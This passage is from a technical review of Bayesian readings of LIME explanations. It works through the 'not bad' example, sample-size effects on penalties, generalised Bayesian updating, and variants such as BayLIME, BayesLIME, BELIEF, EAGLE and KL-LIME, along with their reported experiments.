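The best reply is that probability can describe incomplete knowledge as well as randomness. A text with 100 distinct words has about 10³⁰ masks, and LIME queries 5,000 of them. Another random draw of masks would give slightly different coefficients, and they would differ more if the surrogate fit worse, so misfit has much the same effect as noise. The analyst also doesn't have to believe that the classifier adds up word weights. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief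 Distributions*, point out that a posterior can describe beliefs about which model in a family is closest to the truth, even if every model in the family is wrong. For LIME, that model is the surrogate that would fit best if LIME could query every mask.

The reply is even stronger for tabular data. Tabular LIME draws an actual value, such as an age, from within a bin, so two samples with the same mask can get different outputs. This variation is random given the mask, which is the surrogate's only input. But the width of the posterior is right only if misfit grows with distance at the rate the kernel implies, and there is no particular reason to expect this, because users choose the kernel to define a neighbourhood.

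### Ten copies of the same four texts

The number of samples is a more serious problem. In the plug-in comparison, with 2s² = 0.02 and a cost of 1 per feature, "not" alone beat the two-word explanation by 1.7 to 1. Suppose the analyst repeats every query. The classifier gives the same answers, so the analyst learns nothing, but the loss is a sum and grows with each copy:

| Copies of each text | Score, "not" | Score, both words | Odds |
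|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.56 | 1.7 to 1 for "not" |
| 3 | 13.0 | 12.7 | 1.4 to 1 for both |
| 10 | 41.0 | 37.6 | 31 to 1 for both |
| 1,250 | 5,001 | 4,446 | about 10²⁴¹ to 1 for both |

Lower scores are better. Ten copies reverse the preference and make it look fairly decisive. The same reversal happens with marginal likelihoods. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 on each coefficient, a single copy favours "not", but ten copies favour both words by about 7 to 1.

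The error model causes the reversal by treating ten identical gaps as ten independent errors that happen to agree. A more careful Bayesian analysis could treat the misfit as a fixed, unknown function of the mask. Ten copies would then share one error and count as one observation. This works well for exact copies, but for similar masks the analyst has to specify how similar their misfits are, and the likelihood no longer reduces to LIME's weighted sum of squares.

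The ordinary model can be defended on the grounds that LIME rarely repeats masks in a long text, so more queries provide new information about the black box and justify more confidence in the coefficients. But under a fixed penalty per word, more queries also lead to longer explanations, even though they don't increase how many words a person can read.

A simple fix is to average the loss instead of summing it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) writes LIME's loss as an expectation over samples, so the number of samples no longer affects the trade-off between loss and penalty. In the example, a penalty of 0.02 per feature against the summed loss becomes 0.005 against the average, and "not" is selected with any number of copies.

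Averaging the loss gives a sensible objective but an odd posterior, because the implied prior depends on the number of planned queries in a way that nobody's beliefs about a classifier do. To keep the summed likelihood and get the same choice from 5,000 samples, the analyst would need to raise the penalty per word from 1 to 1,250. Each extra word would then multiply the prior by exp(−1,250), and doubling the number of queries would double the exponent.

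### What a hard cap can express

Ribeiro and colleagues avoid the sample-size problem by capping the number of features at K. With K = 1, exact minimisation returns "not" whether it uses four queries or 40. But the cap gives every larger explanation a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise. If 11 words matter and K is 10, the explanation must omit one of them, however strong the evidence for it. Explanations within the cap are compared only on fit, so the objective never trades fit against simplicity.

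One can defend the cap as part of defining the candidate explanations, since every statistical analysis considers only some family of models. On this view, the posterior ranks the explanations short enough to use, and the Bayesian reading still holds, but it does not imply that the data or the prior favoured a short explanation.

A cap may also pick the same explanation as some penalty per word, as K = 1 does for "not bad". But the range of matching penalties differs between instances, so a constant K doesn't represent a constant trade-off between fit and simplicity. When features are correlated, there may be no matching penalty. Suppose the smallest errors with no words, one word and two words are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. One word beats none only if the penalty is below 0.1, and beats two only if it is above 0.8. No penalty meets both conditions, so none selects the one-word explanation, although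 K = 1 does.

### A penalty for the reader's sake

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest choosing K according to what the user can handle, which is a fact about the user. If a doctor can use ten words and a patient only three, reading the penalty as a prior implies that they hold different beliefs about the same classifier before seeing any of its outputs. It is more natural to say that they want different things from the explanation. Watson and Floridi go further and equate an explanation's simplicity with its intelligibility to the person who asked for it. They doubt that a mind-independent notion of simplicity makes sense.

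A penalty can express a belief. Someone who knows that a spam filter relies on a short list of trigger words has good reason to expect few non-zero coefficients. But the penalty justified by this knowledge of the filter may be quite different in size from the one that suits a reader.

The same penalty can also express different prior beliefs. *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?* argues that MAP is one Bayesian interpretation among several equally acceptable ones. A penalised fit can also be the mean of a posterior under a different prior, instead of its peak. With normal noise, the posterior mean always solves some penalised regression, a result that Gribonval extends to general linear problems in *Reconciling “priors” & “priors” without prejudice?*. The two interpretations give the same normal prior for ridge regression, but no prior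 makes the lasso fit a posterior mean, because a posterior mean varies smoothly with the data and can't stay at exactly zero over a range of them. Reading exp(−Ω / 2s²) as the analyst's prior is therefore a choice, even when the algebra allows it.

### The best explanation and its rivals

LIME's output for "not bad" omits one explanation that is nearly as good, and for longer texts it can omit many more. Suppose ten words have equal and independent effects and K is 5. The 252 ways to choose five of the ten words are then equally good, so none can have a posterior probability above 0.4%, yet LIME shows only one of them.

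Random sampling breaks the tie, and more samples can make the result more misleading. The difference in summed loss between two tied sets is random, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of samples. Under the error model, this difference divided by a fixed 2s² counts as evidence for the set with the lower loss, so one long run can give nearly all the probability to one set and the next can give it to another.

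Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) note in *From Probability to Consilience* that Bayesian updating gives the relative strength of explanations, and that accepting the one with the highest posterior is a further rule. Bayesian inference therefore does not require reporting only the top-ranked explanation, and software could show its close rivals too.

LIME would first have to find these sets, and K-Lasso and forward selection can miss even the best one. For small inputs, LIME could easily avoid this by scoring every set. With 20 words and K = 6, there are 60,460 possible sets, which would take 0.06 seconds at a million fits a second. With 100 words and K = 10, LIME still needs a shortcut, so its result is more fairly described as a good explanation that the search found than as the best one.

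### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri and colleagues offer a way to keep a posterior without pretending that the black box is noisy. Their update, known as generalised Bayesian updating, is

posterior(g) ∝ prior(g) × exp(−w × loss(g))

where w sets the weight of the data relative to the prior. They derive it by treating the posterior as something to choose. The analyst picks the distribution over surrogates that minimises the expected loss plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Bissiri and colleagues prove that the divergence must take this form if updating on two batches of data in turn is to give the same result as updating on both at once.

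The data don't have to be random. One of their examples is an expert's statement that an angle is close to zero, for which nobody has a probability model. A classifier's fixed outputs are no more problematic. With w = 1/(2s²) and the same prior, every number in the "not bad" example stays the same, but s no longer represents a noise level, which the classifier doesn't have.

A probability density must integrate to one, but a loss can be as large or small as the analyst likes, so something else has to determine w. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) therefore stresses calibrating the loss against the prior, so that the analyst would be willing to offer odds based on the posterior. Bissiri and colleagues suggest that the analyst could state how many observations the prior is worth, give w its own prior, or match the posterior's intervals to conventional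 confidence intervals. They also suggest equalising the expected losses from the data and the prior before any data arrive. In their example with squared loss and a normal prior, this gives w = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the data, just as a normal likelihood would.

None of this solves the sample-size problem. Suppose we estimate σ² from the two-word surrogate's residuals, dividing the loss by the number of samples minus the three fitted parameters. With one copy of each text, σ² is 0.071 and w is 7. With ten copies, σ² is 0.019 and w is 26, so repeating old queries gives each sample more weight. With a penalty of 1 per feature, the surrogate using only "not" wins with one copy, and the two-word surrogate wins by 3.7 to 1 with ten. The problem comes from requiring that batches combine by adding their losses. This is reasonable when each batch brings independent information, but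 copies of old queries bring none.

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) separate belief posteriors, which describe what someone should believe given a probability model of the data, from decision posteriors, which are weights someone chooses to do well on a loss. A loss-based update produces a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log likelihood, apart from its scale and terms that depend on the data alone. They test this by summing exp(−w × loss) over all possible data, and the total must be the same for every candidate.

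LIME's squared loss passes this test if the outputs can be any real number, since a bell curve has the same area wherever its centre lies. But probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. For the empty text, the two-word surrogate's error model is centred on 0.144 with a standard deviation of 0.20, so nearly a quarter of the curve falls below zero. Cutting the curve off at 0 and 1 makes the remaining area depend on the surrogate, so the update is no longer an exact belief posterior. This defect is small when the surrogate's outputs are far from both limits. More importantly, passing the test shows only that a matching likelihood exists, and there is little reason to believe in that likelihood when the black box is deterministic.

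McAlinn and Takanashi argue that, on the decision reading, the prior is a baseline to depart from and need not express a belief. Marginal likelihoods also stop being evidence in the usual sense, because adding a constant to the loss changes them but leaves the posterior the same. LIME's feature sets share one loss, so a common constant would cancel when they are compared, but the comparison would still depend on w.

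McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict data not used in the fit. For "not bad", we can fit each surrogate to three texts and predict the fourth, for each text in turn:

| Features | Weighted error, fitted to all four | Weighted error, held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.174 | 0.41 |
| "bad" | 0.165 | 0.74 |
| "not" | 0.080 | 0.36 |
| both | 0.071 | 1.44 |

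The two-word surrogate does worst because it fits any three texts perfectly and then misses the fourth by 0.8. The surrogate that uses only "not" does best, without any choice of w or Ω. Copies don't change the ranking, provided the analyst holds out all copies of a text together. But selecting by held-out error won't keep explanations of long texts short. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen words, there is little overfitting to detect, so the method will tend to include nearly every word with a real effect.

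### Interpretability as utility

Any preference for a short list then has to come from the reader, and Afrabandpey and colleagues build this into the method. They first fit the most accurate model they can, without regard to readability. They then choose a readable surrogate by minimising

average divergence from the accurate model near the instance + Ω

The divergence is again KL, between the two models' predicted distributions. If both predict normal distributions with the same fixed variance, the divergence is proportional to the squared difference between their outputs, and the objective is LIME's with an averaged loss. But Ω now measures a burden on the reader, counted alongside the harm from an inaccurate explanation, and does not indicate which surrogate is true.

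This works well for the doctor and the patient. In the "not bad" example, adding "bad" to "not" lowers the average loss by 0.0022. A reader whose penalty is 0.005 per word should get "not" alone, and one whose penalty is 0.001 should get both words. The two readers can agree completely about the classifier, and neither's explanation changes if LIME repeats its queries.

Afrabandpey and colleagues compared their approach with building interpretability into the prior, using decision trees as the readable models. They fitted one set of trees directly to the training data, to represent the prior-based approach, and fitted a second set to the predictions of a Bayesian ensemble of trees, to represent their own. Over 50 runs on each of seven datasets, the second set was more accurate at every tree size, with a single exception. The differences were credible for trees of reasonable size but not for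 the smallest trees, which were about equally poor under both approaches.

This is good evidence for fitting an accurate model first, but LIME already does that, since its surrogate learns from the black box's outputs. The experiment doesn't show that LIME's explanations would improve if its users called the penalty a utility. The argument for that change is conceptual, because it avoids assuming a belief that nobody holds.

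The approach also has a proper use for probability when the black box is itself uncertain. Afrabandpey and colleagues explained a Bayesian neural network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s by fitting a separate surrogate to each of several draws from the network's posterior. Early in training, the surrogates disagreed about whether the upper loop of a digit indicated a 3 or an 8. After full training, they mostly agreed on which parts indicated which digit but differed on how much each part contributed. These differences reflect real uncertainty about the network's parameters, which a classifier with fixed parameters doesn't have.

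### Simplicity as a sign of truth

A simplicity prior would be reasonable if simple explanations were more likely to be true. Wojtowicz and DeDeo come closest to defending one. They split the log posterior of an explanation into separate values. Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each fact on its own, and co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the facts together than separately. Simplicity and other values that don't depend on the data enter through the prior. They cite experiments on diagnosing fictional diseases in which people's preferences fitted descriptiveness minus a constant penalty for elaborate explanations.

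LIME's error model treats the errors as independent, so the co-explanation term in the decomposition is exactly zero for every surrogate, and LIME's score consists only of descriptiveness and simplicity. The most interesting fact about "not bad" is that the effect of "bad" depends on "not". This is a pattern across the four outputs, and the score gives an additive surrogate no credit for capturing it.

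Wojtowicz and DeDeo also accept that people value simplicity for reasons unrelated to truth. Simple explanations are easier to remember and teach, and people make fewer mistakes when using them. The experiments show how people judge explanations, which is relevant to designing LIME's output, but they can't show that a neural network is likely to behave like a sum of a few terms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish explanatory virtues, which indicate truth, from values, which are whatever researchers happen to prize. They count simplicity as a virtue. One of their criteria, taken from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation should be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

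log accuracy − complexity

where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data. Apart from constants, this is LIME's objective with the sign reversed. "Not" alone meets the criterion with four samples, since adding, removing or swapping a word lowers its score. With ten copies of each text it fails, because adding "bad" now raises the score.

Much of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument doesn't apply to LIME, because it concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. A valid explanation in that field must refer to real entities inside the network and trace a causal chain from step to step. Such an explanation can be true, so it makes sense to ask whether its simplicity is a sign of truth, but LIME's surrogate doesn't describe the network's internals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also warn that different measures of simplicity can rank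 explanations differently. LIME's budget counts entities, so a common word and an obscure technical term are treated as equally simple.

### A frontier in place of a score

Watson and Floridi measure accuracy and simplicity separately rather than combining them into one number. They imagine a game in which Alice wants to understand a prediction and Bob, who can query the black box, builds surrogates for her. An explanation's accuracy depends on how closely Bob's surrogate matches the black box, and its simplicity on how well Alice learns to predict the surrogate's answers. They also measure relevance by the expected utility of the best action open to Alice once she has the explanation.

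They illustrate relevance with a bank that lends only to people who are white or wealthy. Alice is black and poor, and the bank refuses her a loan. "Because of your finances" and "because of your race" are equally simple, and each misclassifies one in four types of applicant. Suppose suing the bank is worth 5 to Alice if race was the reason and −1 if wealth was. If each explanation makes her 90% sure of the reason it names, suing has an expected value of 4.4 after the explanation about race and −0.4 after the one about money, so only the first gives her a reason to sue. A posterior based on fit and length can't separate the two explanations. LIME with K = 1 would produce an exact tie, though with K = 2 it would list both factors with equal weights, so the tight limit on features is part of the problem here.

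Watson and Floridi also object that LIME doesn't let users choose a contrast. They say that by default LIME explains how a prediction differs from the mean, but someone with an average credit score may want to know why it wasn't better than average.

Their game produces a Pareto frontier rather than a single winner. The frontier is the set of explanations that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. For "not bad", with the number of words as a rough measure of simplicity, it contains the empty explanation, "not" alone, and "not" and "bad" together. "Bad" alone drops out because "not" is just as short and fits better. Finding these three explanations doesn't require a prior, s² or an exchange rate between words and error, and using ten copies of each text doesn't change which explanations are on the frontier.

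Alice still has to choose an explanation from the frontier, which may contain none that she finds accurate, simple and relevant enough. Scoring relevance also requires her options, beliefs and utilities, which Watson and Floridi acknowledge is a lot to ask. A plain list of the best explanation at each length, with its error, would require much less from her and still show how much accuracy each extra word adds.

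## Versions of LIME with explicit priors and posteriors

Several methods replace LIME's final fit with Bayesian linear regression, so each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. One of them, BayLIME, uses the prior to bring in outside knowledge about the black box. Another, BayesLIME, keeps the prior weak and uses the posterior to show how much each weight might change with more samples. Neither method assigns probabilities to competing sets of features, which Bayesian model selection would do.

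### BayLIME: outside knowledge as a prior

Zhao and colleagues designed BayLIME for black boxes that are slow to query. In their example, an image network labelled a photograph "Bernese mountain dog". A 20-second limit allowed only about 100 samples, and three runs with that many samples highlighted noticeably different patches.

BayLIME gives the weights a normal prior with mean μ₀ and precision λ₀, where precision is one divided by the variance. The errors have precision α, which is 1/s² in the notation used so far. The posterior mean is then

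(λ₀I + αXᵀWX)⁻¹ (λ₀μ₀ + αXᵀWX β̂)

where X holds the masks, W the proximity weights, I is the identity matrix and β̂ is the ordinary weighted least-squares estimate. With a single feature, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and the same proximity weight w for all n samples, this reduces to

(λ₀μ₀ + αwn β̂) / (λ₀ + αwn)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate from the new data. Zhao and colleagues interpret λ₀ as the number of data points on which the prior is based and αwn as the effective number of new ones. If λ₀ is 20, α is 1, w is 0.5 and n is 100, the prior mean gets a weight of 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

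This interpretation is literally correct only when α is 1. In general, the prior counts as λ₀/α samples of full weight, and this ratio is also the equivalent ridge penalty. A classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.25 and α will normally be at least 4. If s is 0.1, α is 100, and the prior in the example counts as only a fifth of a sample. Someone who sets λ₀ by counting past cases could therefore give the prior much less influence than they intended.

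BayLIME has three settings:

| Setting | Prior mean μ₀ | Prior precision λ₀ | Error precision α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-informative | Zero | Fitted | Fitted |
| Partially informative | Supplied | Supplied | Fitted |
| Fully informative | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied |

"Fitted" means chosen to maximise the marginal likelihood. The non-informative setting fits both precisions this way, which amounts to ridge regression with a penalty chosen from the data. BayLIME does not use the marginal likelihood to choose features. In their image experiments, Zhao and colleagues used every feature when samples outnumbered features, and otherwise picked five with K-Lasso.

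### What the priors changed

To test consistency, Zhao and colleagues explained Boston house-price predictions 200 times each and compared the feature rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). Without an informative prior, BayLIME was indistinguishable from LIME, as expected, since the two methods then differ only in the size of a ridge penalty. Both had low agreement below about 200 samples.

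Informative priors raised agreement, more so with λ₀/α at 200 than at 20. The prior mean was the average of earlier LIME explanations for similar houses. It stayed the same in all 200 repeats, so some of the gain was automatic. A method that ignored the black box and returned the prior every time would have a perfect W of 1. Agreement could fall at first as samples were added, because noisy estimates began to replace the fixed prior.

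The same caution applies to the results for kernel width. Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of widths and measured how much the explanation changed relative to the change in width. Informative priors clearly reduced this sensitivity, while non-informative priors again gave about the same result as LIME. The prior doesn't depend on the kernel, so giving it more influence necessarily makes the kernel matter less.

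The stronger evidence comes from a test with a known right answer. Zhao and colleagues used two traffic-sign classifiers with backdoors, meaning that someone had trained them to give a wrong answer whenever a small trigger pattern appeared in the image. A good explanation of such an answer should highlight the trigger. For the prior, they used Neural Cleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct triggers, and blurred its output to cover nearby pixels. They measured overlap as the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover. The averages over 500 images were:

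| Method | BadNet attack | TrojanAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |

BayLIME's overlap is about 6% higher than LIME's in both cases. The gain is small, but BayLIME achieved it with a poor prior. For BadNet, the reconstructed trigger missed the real one completely but was close enough for the blurred version to help.

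In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took the prior from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal gradients to find important regions. They tested three image networks on 1,000 images for each sample size, removing or restoring patches in order of importance and recording how quickly the predicted probability changed. With about 100 to 400 samples, BayLIME did better than LIME, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM alone, and its lead over LIME shrank as the number of samples grew. But this version is no longer model-agnostic, because Grad-CAM needs access to the network's gradients.

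### When the prior is wrong

Zhao and colleagues raise the main objection themselves: with a bad prior, BayLIME could give explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". The "not bad" example shows how. Suppose an analyst takes a prior from a dictionary of positive and negative words, which gives "bad" a mean of −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With one copy of each of the four texts and s at 0.1, the least-squares weight of +0.133 has a precision of 50, against 100 for the prior. The posterior mean is

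(100 × −0.3 + 50 × 0.133) / 150 = −0.16

BayLIME would give "bad" a negative weight on every run, even though deleting the word lowers this review's score by 0.4. With 1,250 copies of each text, the weight would return to 0.13. The prior can therefore do the most harm when there are few samples, which is the situation BayLIME was designed for.

Zhao and colleagues reply that a prior is evidence, and that discarding evidence without a good reason is unwise. They also rule out choosing a prior because the resulting explanation looks good. This is a fair defence of priors from a tool with a known track record, such as a backdoor detector. It is less convincing for priors based on "similar" instances, since they admit they have no rigorous way to decide which instances are similar.

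Later comparisons often leave out the informative prior. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) used BayLIME's default zero-centred prior to keep the comparison fair and general, so it tested little more than LIME with a different ridge penalty.

BayLIME also produces a posterior precision for its weights, from which a user could calculate intervals. These intervals would describe uncertainty about the best-fitting weights, given the samples and the prior, but not how badly a linear surrogate fits. Zhao and colleagues left the use of this posterior confidence to future work.

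### BELIEF: a prior against sign flips

*SLICE* (2024) uses a different kind of prior to address one symptom of instability in image explanations. A patch may count towards the prediction in one run and against it in the next. *SLICE* measures this inconsistency with sign entropy, which is zero if a patch's weight always has the same sign and highest if both signs are equally common. It removes patches with high sign entropy as spurious.

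Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2025), in *BELIEF*, put a prior on the regression weights that favours low sign entropy and encourages sparsity. Their method also drops features during fitting. They report much better consistency and fidelity than LIME and its earlier variants, and quality similar to SLICE's in much less time.

BayLIME does not always solve this problem completely. In an example in the supplement to *SLICE*, BayLIME's patches kept their signs between runs, but their order of importance within the positive and negative groups changed.

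The sign-entropy prior is hard to interpret as a belief about the black box, because sign flips between runs come from the sampling procedure and the classifier is fixed. The prior seems closer to a preference for stable output, although one could defend it as a belief that most patches have no effect, since weights near zero change sign most easily.

But a coefficient near zero doesn't always mean that a feature is unimportant. With equal weights on all four texts of "not bad", the coefficient of "bad" was zero, so its sign would vary randomly from run to run. A method that removes features with unstable signs would probably drop "bad", although deleting it changes the classifier's output by 0.4 whether or not "not" is present.

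BELIEF selects features, which BayLIME's prior does not, but it does so as part of the optimisation and does not compare the posterior probabilities of different feature sets. Bora and colleagues claim benefits in consistency, fidelity and speed, but do not claim to provide an interval for each weight.

### BayesLIME: credible intervals for the weights

Slack and colleagues keep LIME's weights and add a measure of uncertainty. BayesLIME uses the error model and the normal prior from the derivation of LIME's objective. It also puts a very weak prior on s² itself, so the data determine its value. The posterior has a closed form:

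- Given s², the weights are normal with mean VXᵀWy and covariance s²V, where V = (XᵀWX + I)⁻¹ and y holds the black box's outputs.
- The estimate of s² is the weighted squared error plus the sum of the squared feature weights, divided by the number of samples.
- After averaging over s², each weight follows Student's t distribution, which is almost normal with 100 samples or more.

A 95% credible interval is a range that contains a feature's weight with posterior probability 95%. BayesLIME's posterior has a closed form, so it can be computed without slow simulation. BayesLIME took 20.3 seconds to explain one ImageNet prediction, compared with 139.2 seconds for an earlier Bayesian method that relied on simulation.

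Suppose BayesLIME explains "not bad" with an intercept added, each text occurs equally often, and the proximity weight halves with each deleted word:

| Samples | Weight of "bad" | 95% interval | Estimated s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.124 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 0.133 | 0.12 to 0.14 | 0.13 |

The interval shrinks because more samples determine the best-fitting weight more precisely. The estimate of s hardly changes, because the surrogate fits the classifier equally badly in both cases. Slack and colleagues prove in general that, as the number of samples grows, the uncertainty about the weights goes to zero and the error term converges to the misfit of the linear surrogate.

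The credible interval therefore covers only sampling error. Misfit makes it wider at a given sample size, but enough samples can make it arbitrarily narrow, however poorly the surrogate fits. In the example, both intervals exclude both actual effects of "bad", which are −0.4 on its own and +0.4 after "not". A user who reads "between 0.12 and 0.14" as the range of the word's effects on the classifier will be misled.

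BayesLIME reports misfit separately, as the posterior density of the error at zero. A higher density means that the surrogate follows the black box more closely. A user needs both the interval and the density, since a narrow interval with a low density means that the estimate is precise but the surrogate is poor.

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) gives an example of an error that more sampling can't remove. On four benchmarks, LIME with 100,000 samples had a higher error, on the paper's own measure, than two rival methods with 100. The paper attributes this to a constraint that LIME's surrogate violates and the rivals satisfy. The comparison probably favours methods built around that constraint, but LIME's error also stayed flat as the number of samples grew, and on two of the datasets 100,000 samples were no better than 500.

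The intervals also omit uncertainty about which features belong in the explanation. To get a short list, Slack and colleagues suggest picking the top K features with LIME's usual selection methods and then fitting BayesLIME to those, so the posterior treats the chosen set as given. If many words are equally important and K is small, each run could select different words and report narrow intervals for them, without showing that equally important words were left out.

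### How many samples a given interval needs

LIME's user has to choose the number of samples without much guidance. BayesLIME can estimate it from a small first batch. If the batch has S samples, an average proximity weight of π̄ and an estimated residual variance of s², the number of further samples needed for a 95% interval of ±h is

4s² / [π̄ × (h / 1.96)²] − S

The 4 comes from assuming that each part of the input is present half the time, as in LIME's default image sampler. In tabular LIME with four bins, each feature stays in its bin a quarter of the time, so the requirement would be about a third higher.

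For "not bad", s² is 0.0178 and π̄ is 0.5625. An interval of ±0.05 needs about 195 samples in total, and halving its width would take four times as many. Slack and colleagues call the target in their formula the width of the interval, but their derivation sets it to 1.96 standard deviations, which is half the width. Someone who enters 0.1, expecting an interval 0.1 wide, would get about 49 samples and an interval 0.2 wide.

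To test the formula, they took 200 initial samples for each of 100 images of the handwritten digit 4 and predicted how many samples they would need to reach each of six target widths. The widths they then observed were close to the targets. The number of samples varied between images, from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest target and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed default such as 5,000 will therefore be more than some predictions need and too few for others.

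### Are the intervals calibrated?

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Slack and colleagues computed intervals from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the weight estimated from 10,000. They also tested BayesSHAP, which uses the same regression with KernelSHAP's weights:

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 95.5% | 87.9% |
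| German Credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, seven classes | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's results are good, and BayesSHAP's are somewhat weaker. The results are also direct evidence against a worry about the error model, which treats misfit as noise even though the black boxes contain none. The model still predicted fairly accurately how much the weights would vary with the choice of samples.

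The "true" weight in this test is the same method's estimate from more samples, so the test measures only sampling error. For "not bad", the reference weight for "bad" would be 0.133, and an interval containing it would count as correct even though the surrogate can't represent the word's two opposite effects.

Calibration also depends on keeping the prior on s² weak. When Slack and colleagues gave that prior the weight of 100 observations and centred it on almost no misfit, coverage for one digit fell to 72.2%. Priors that assumed a very large misfit made the intervals too wide, with 100% coverage. Slack and colleagues recommend uninformative priors because users rarely know in advance how well a linear surrogate fits.

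### Choosing informative samples

BayesLIME can also use its posterior to choose which samples to query. This method, called focused sampling, draws a pool of candidate masks and favours those where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. On images of French bulldogs, focused sampling came within a set distance of the explanation computed from 10,000 samples after 300 queries, while random sampling needed at least 450.

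Slack and colleagues also report that BayesLIME and BayesSHAP were on average 53% more stable than LIME and KernelSHAP. This gain probably comes from the focused sampling. With the same samples and ridge penalty, BayesLIME's posterior mean is identical to LIME's weights, so the Bayesian formula can't make the weights more stable. The test measured how much the explanation changed between slightly different inputs, not between repeated runs on the same input.

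EAGLE, the method introduced in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, uses the same regression with a different rule for choosing samples. It picks the masks with the largest expected information gain, meaning the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. For a mask z, this gain is

½ log(1 + π(z) × zᵀVz)

where zᵀVz is large when the current samples say little about the surrogate's output at z, and π(z) is the proximity weight. BayesLIME's rule uses zᵀVz without the proximity weight, so it may spend queries on distant samples that will barely count in the fit.

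Neither score ranks candidates by the black box's outputs, because V depends only on the masks and their weights. EAGLE can therefore find masks that are informative for a linear surrogate, but it can't search for places where the black box behaves unexpectedly.

EAGLE's rule also has the problem of treating misfit as noise. For "not bad", without an intercept and with V starting at I, π(z) × zᵀVz is 2 for the full review, 0.5 for each one-word text and 0 for the empty text, so the rule picks the full review first. After that query, the values are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, so the rule would pick the full review again, although the classifier would return the same answer. This matters less for long texts and images with many patches, where a random pool of candidates will rarely contain exact repeats.

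The experiments compared the top five features across repeated runs using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists with four features in common score 0.67. Each explanation used 500 queries, and the averages cover 50 instances per dataset:

| Dataset | LIME | BayLIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.772 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
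| German Credit | 0.645 | 0.678 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| Adult Income | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.674 | 0.822 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.617 | 0.785 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.733 | 0.720 | 0.765 | 0.861 |
| ImageNet | 0.704 | 0.739 | 0.755 | 0.825 |

EAGLE is the most stable of these four methods on every dataset, though two non-Bayesian methods each beat it on one dataset. BayesLIME is no more stable than LIME on the tabular data, so credible intervals and focused sampling don't guarantee repeatable lists. This result is consistent with the 53% gain, which concerned nearby inputs.

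EAGLE also needed only 60 to 240 queries to match the consistency that BayesLIME reached with 500, on a metric from BELIEF that combines sign flips and rankings. It needed 310 to 390 to match BayesLIME's reduction in joint uncertainty about the weights. The second comparison is less informative, because EAGLE's rule is designed to reduce that uncertainty.

Using fewer queries doesn't always save time. On COMPAS, where the black box is a random forest, an explanation with 500 samples took 0.11 seconds with LIME, 14.6 with BayesLIME and 8.2 with EAGLE. If LIME's time keeps growing at the same rate, 5,000 random samples would take about a second. For a black box this fast, running LIME with more samples is the simpler choice. EAGLE makes more sense when each query is slow.

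EAGLE's intervals, like BayesLIME's, cover sampling error around the best linear fit and take the set of features as given. The paper's guarantee on the number of samples assumes that the black box is linear apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover misfit either. In the examples shown, EAGLE's 90% intervals were narrower than BayesLIME's and BayLIME's, but the paper does not test how often they contain the right value. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they remain calibrated, and a stronger prior would also narrow them.

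### Explaining a black box that is itself uncertain

Peltola developed KL-LIME to carry the uncertainty in a Bayesian neural network's parameters into the explanation. KL-LIME fits a separate surrogate to each of many draws from the network's posterior, as does the later experiment by Afrabandpey and colleagues. Each fit is a Kullback–Leibler projection, which minimises the average KL divergence from the network to the surrogate near the instance, plus the complexity penalty. The spread of the explanations shows how much the network's uncertainty affects each surrogate weight.

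When the network gives a class probability p and the surrogate gives it probability q, the divergence is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Peltola's surrogate is a logistic regression, which passes the sum of the weights through an S-shaped curve to keep the result between 0 and 1. LIME's linear surrogate can produce values outside that range, which are not valid probabilities.

KL-LIME also has a scale, called relative explanatory power, for deciding how long an explanation should be. It is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's divergence to that of a surrogate with no features. For "not bad", with the proximity weight halving for each deleted word and no penalty, "bad" alone scores 0.05, "not" alone 0.51 and both words 0.56. A user can see that adding "bad" to "not" helps little and that no additive explanation of this review would be very faithful.

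Peltola demonstrated the method on a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with 100 posterior draws and 1,000 perturbed samples. For an 8 that the network had mistaken for a 3, explanatory power levelled off at about 0.85, and Peltola showed an explanation that scored 0.8. The right-hand parts of the image counted towards a 3, and the left side of the upper loop, where the explanations varied most, counted towards an 8.

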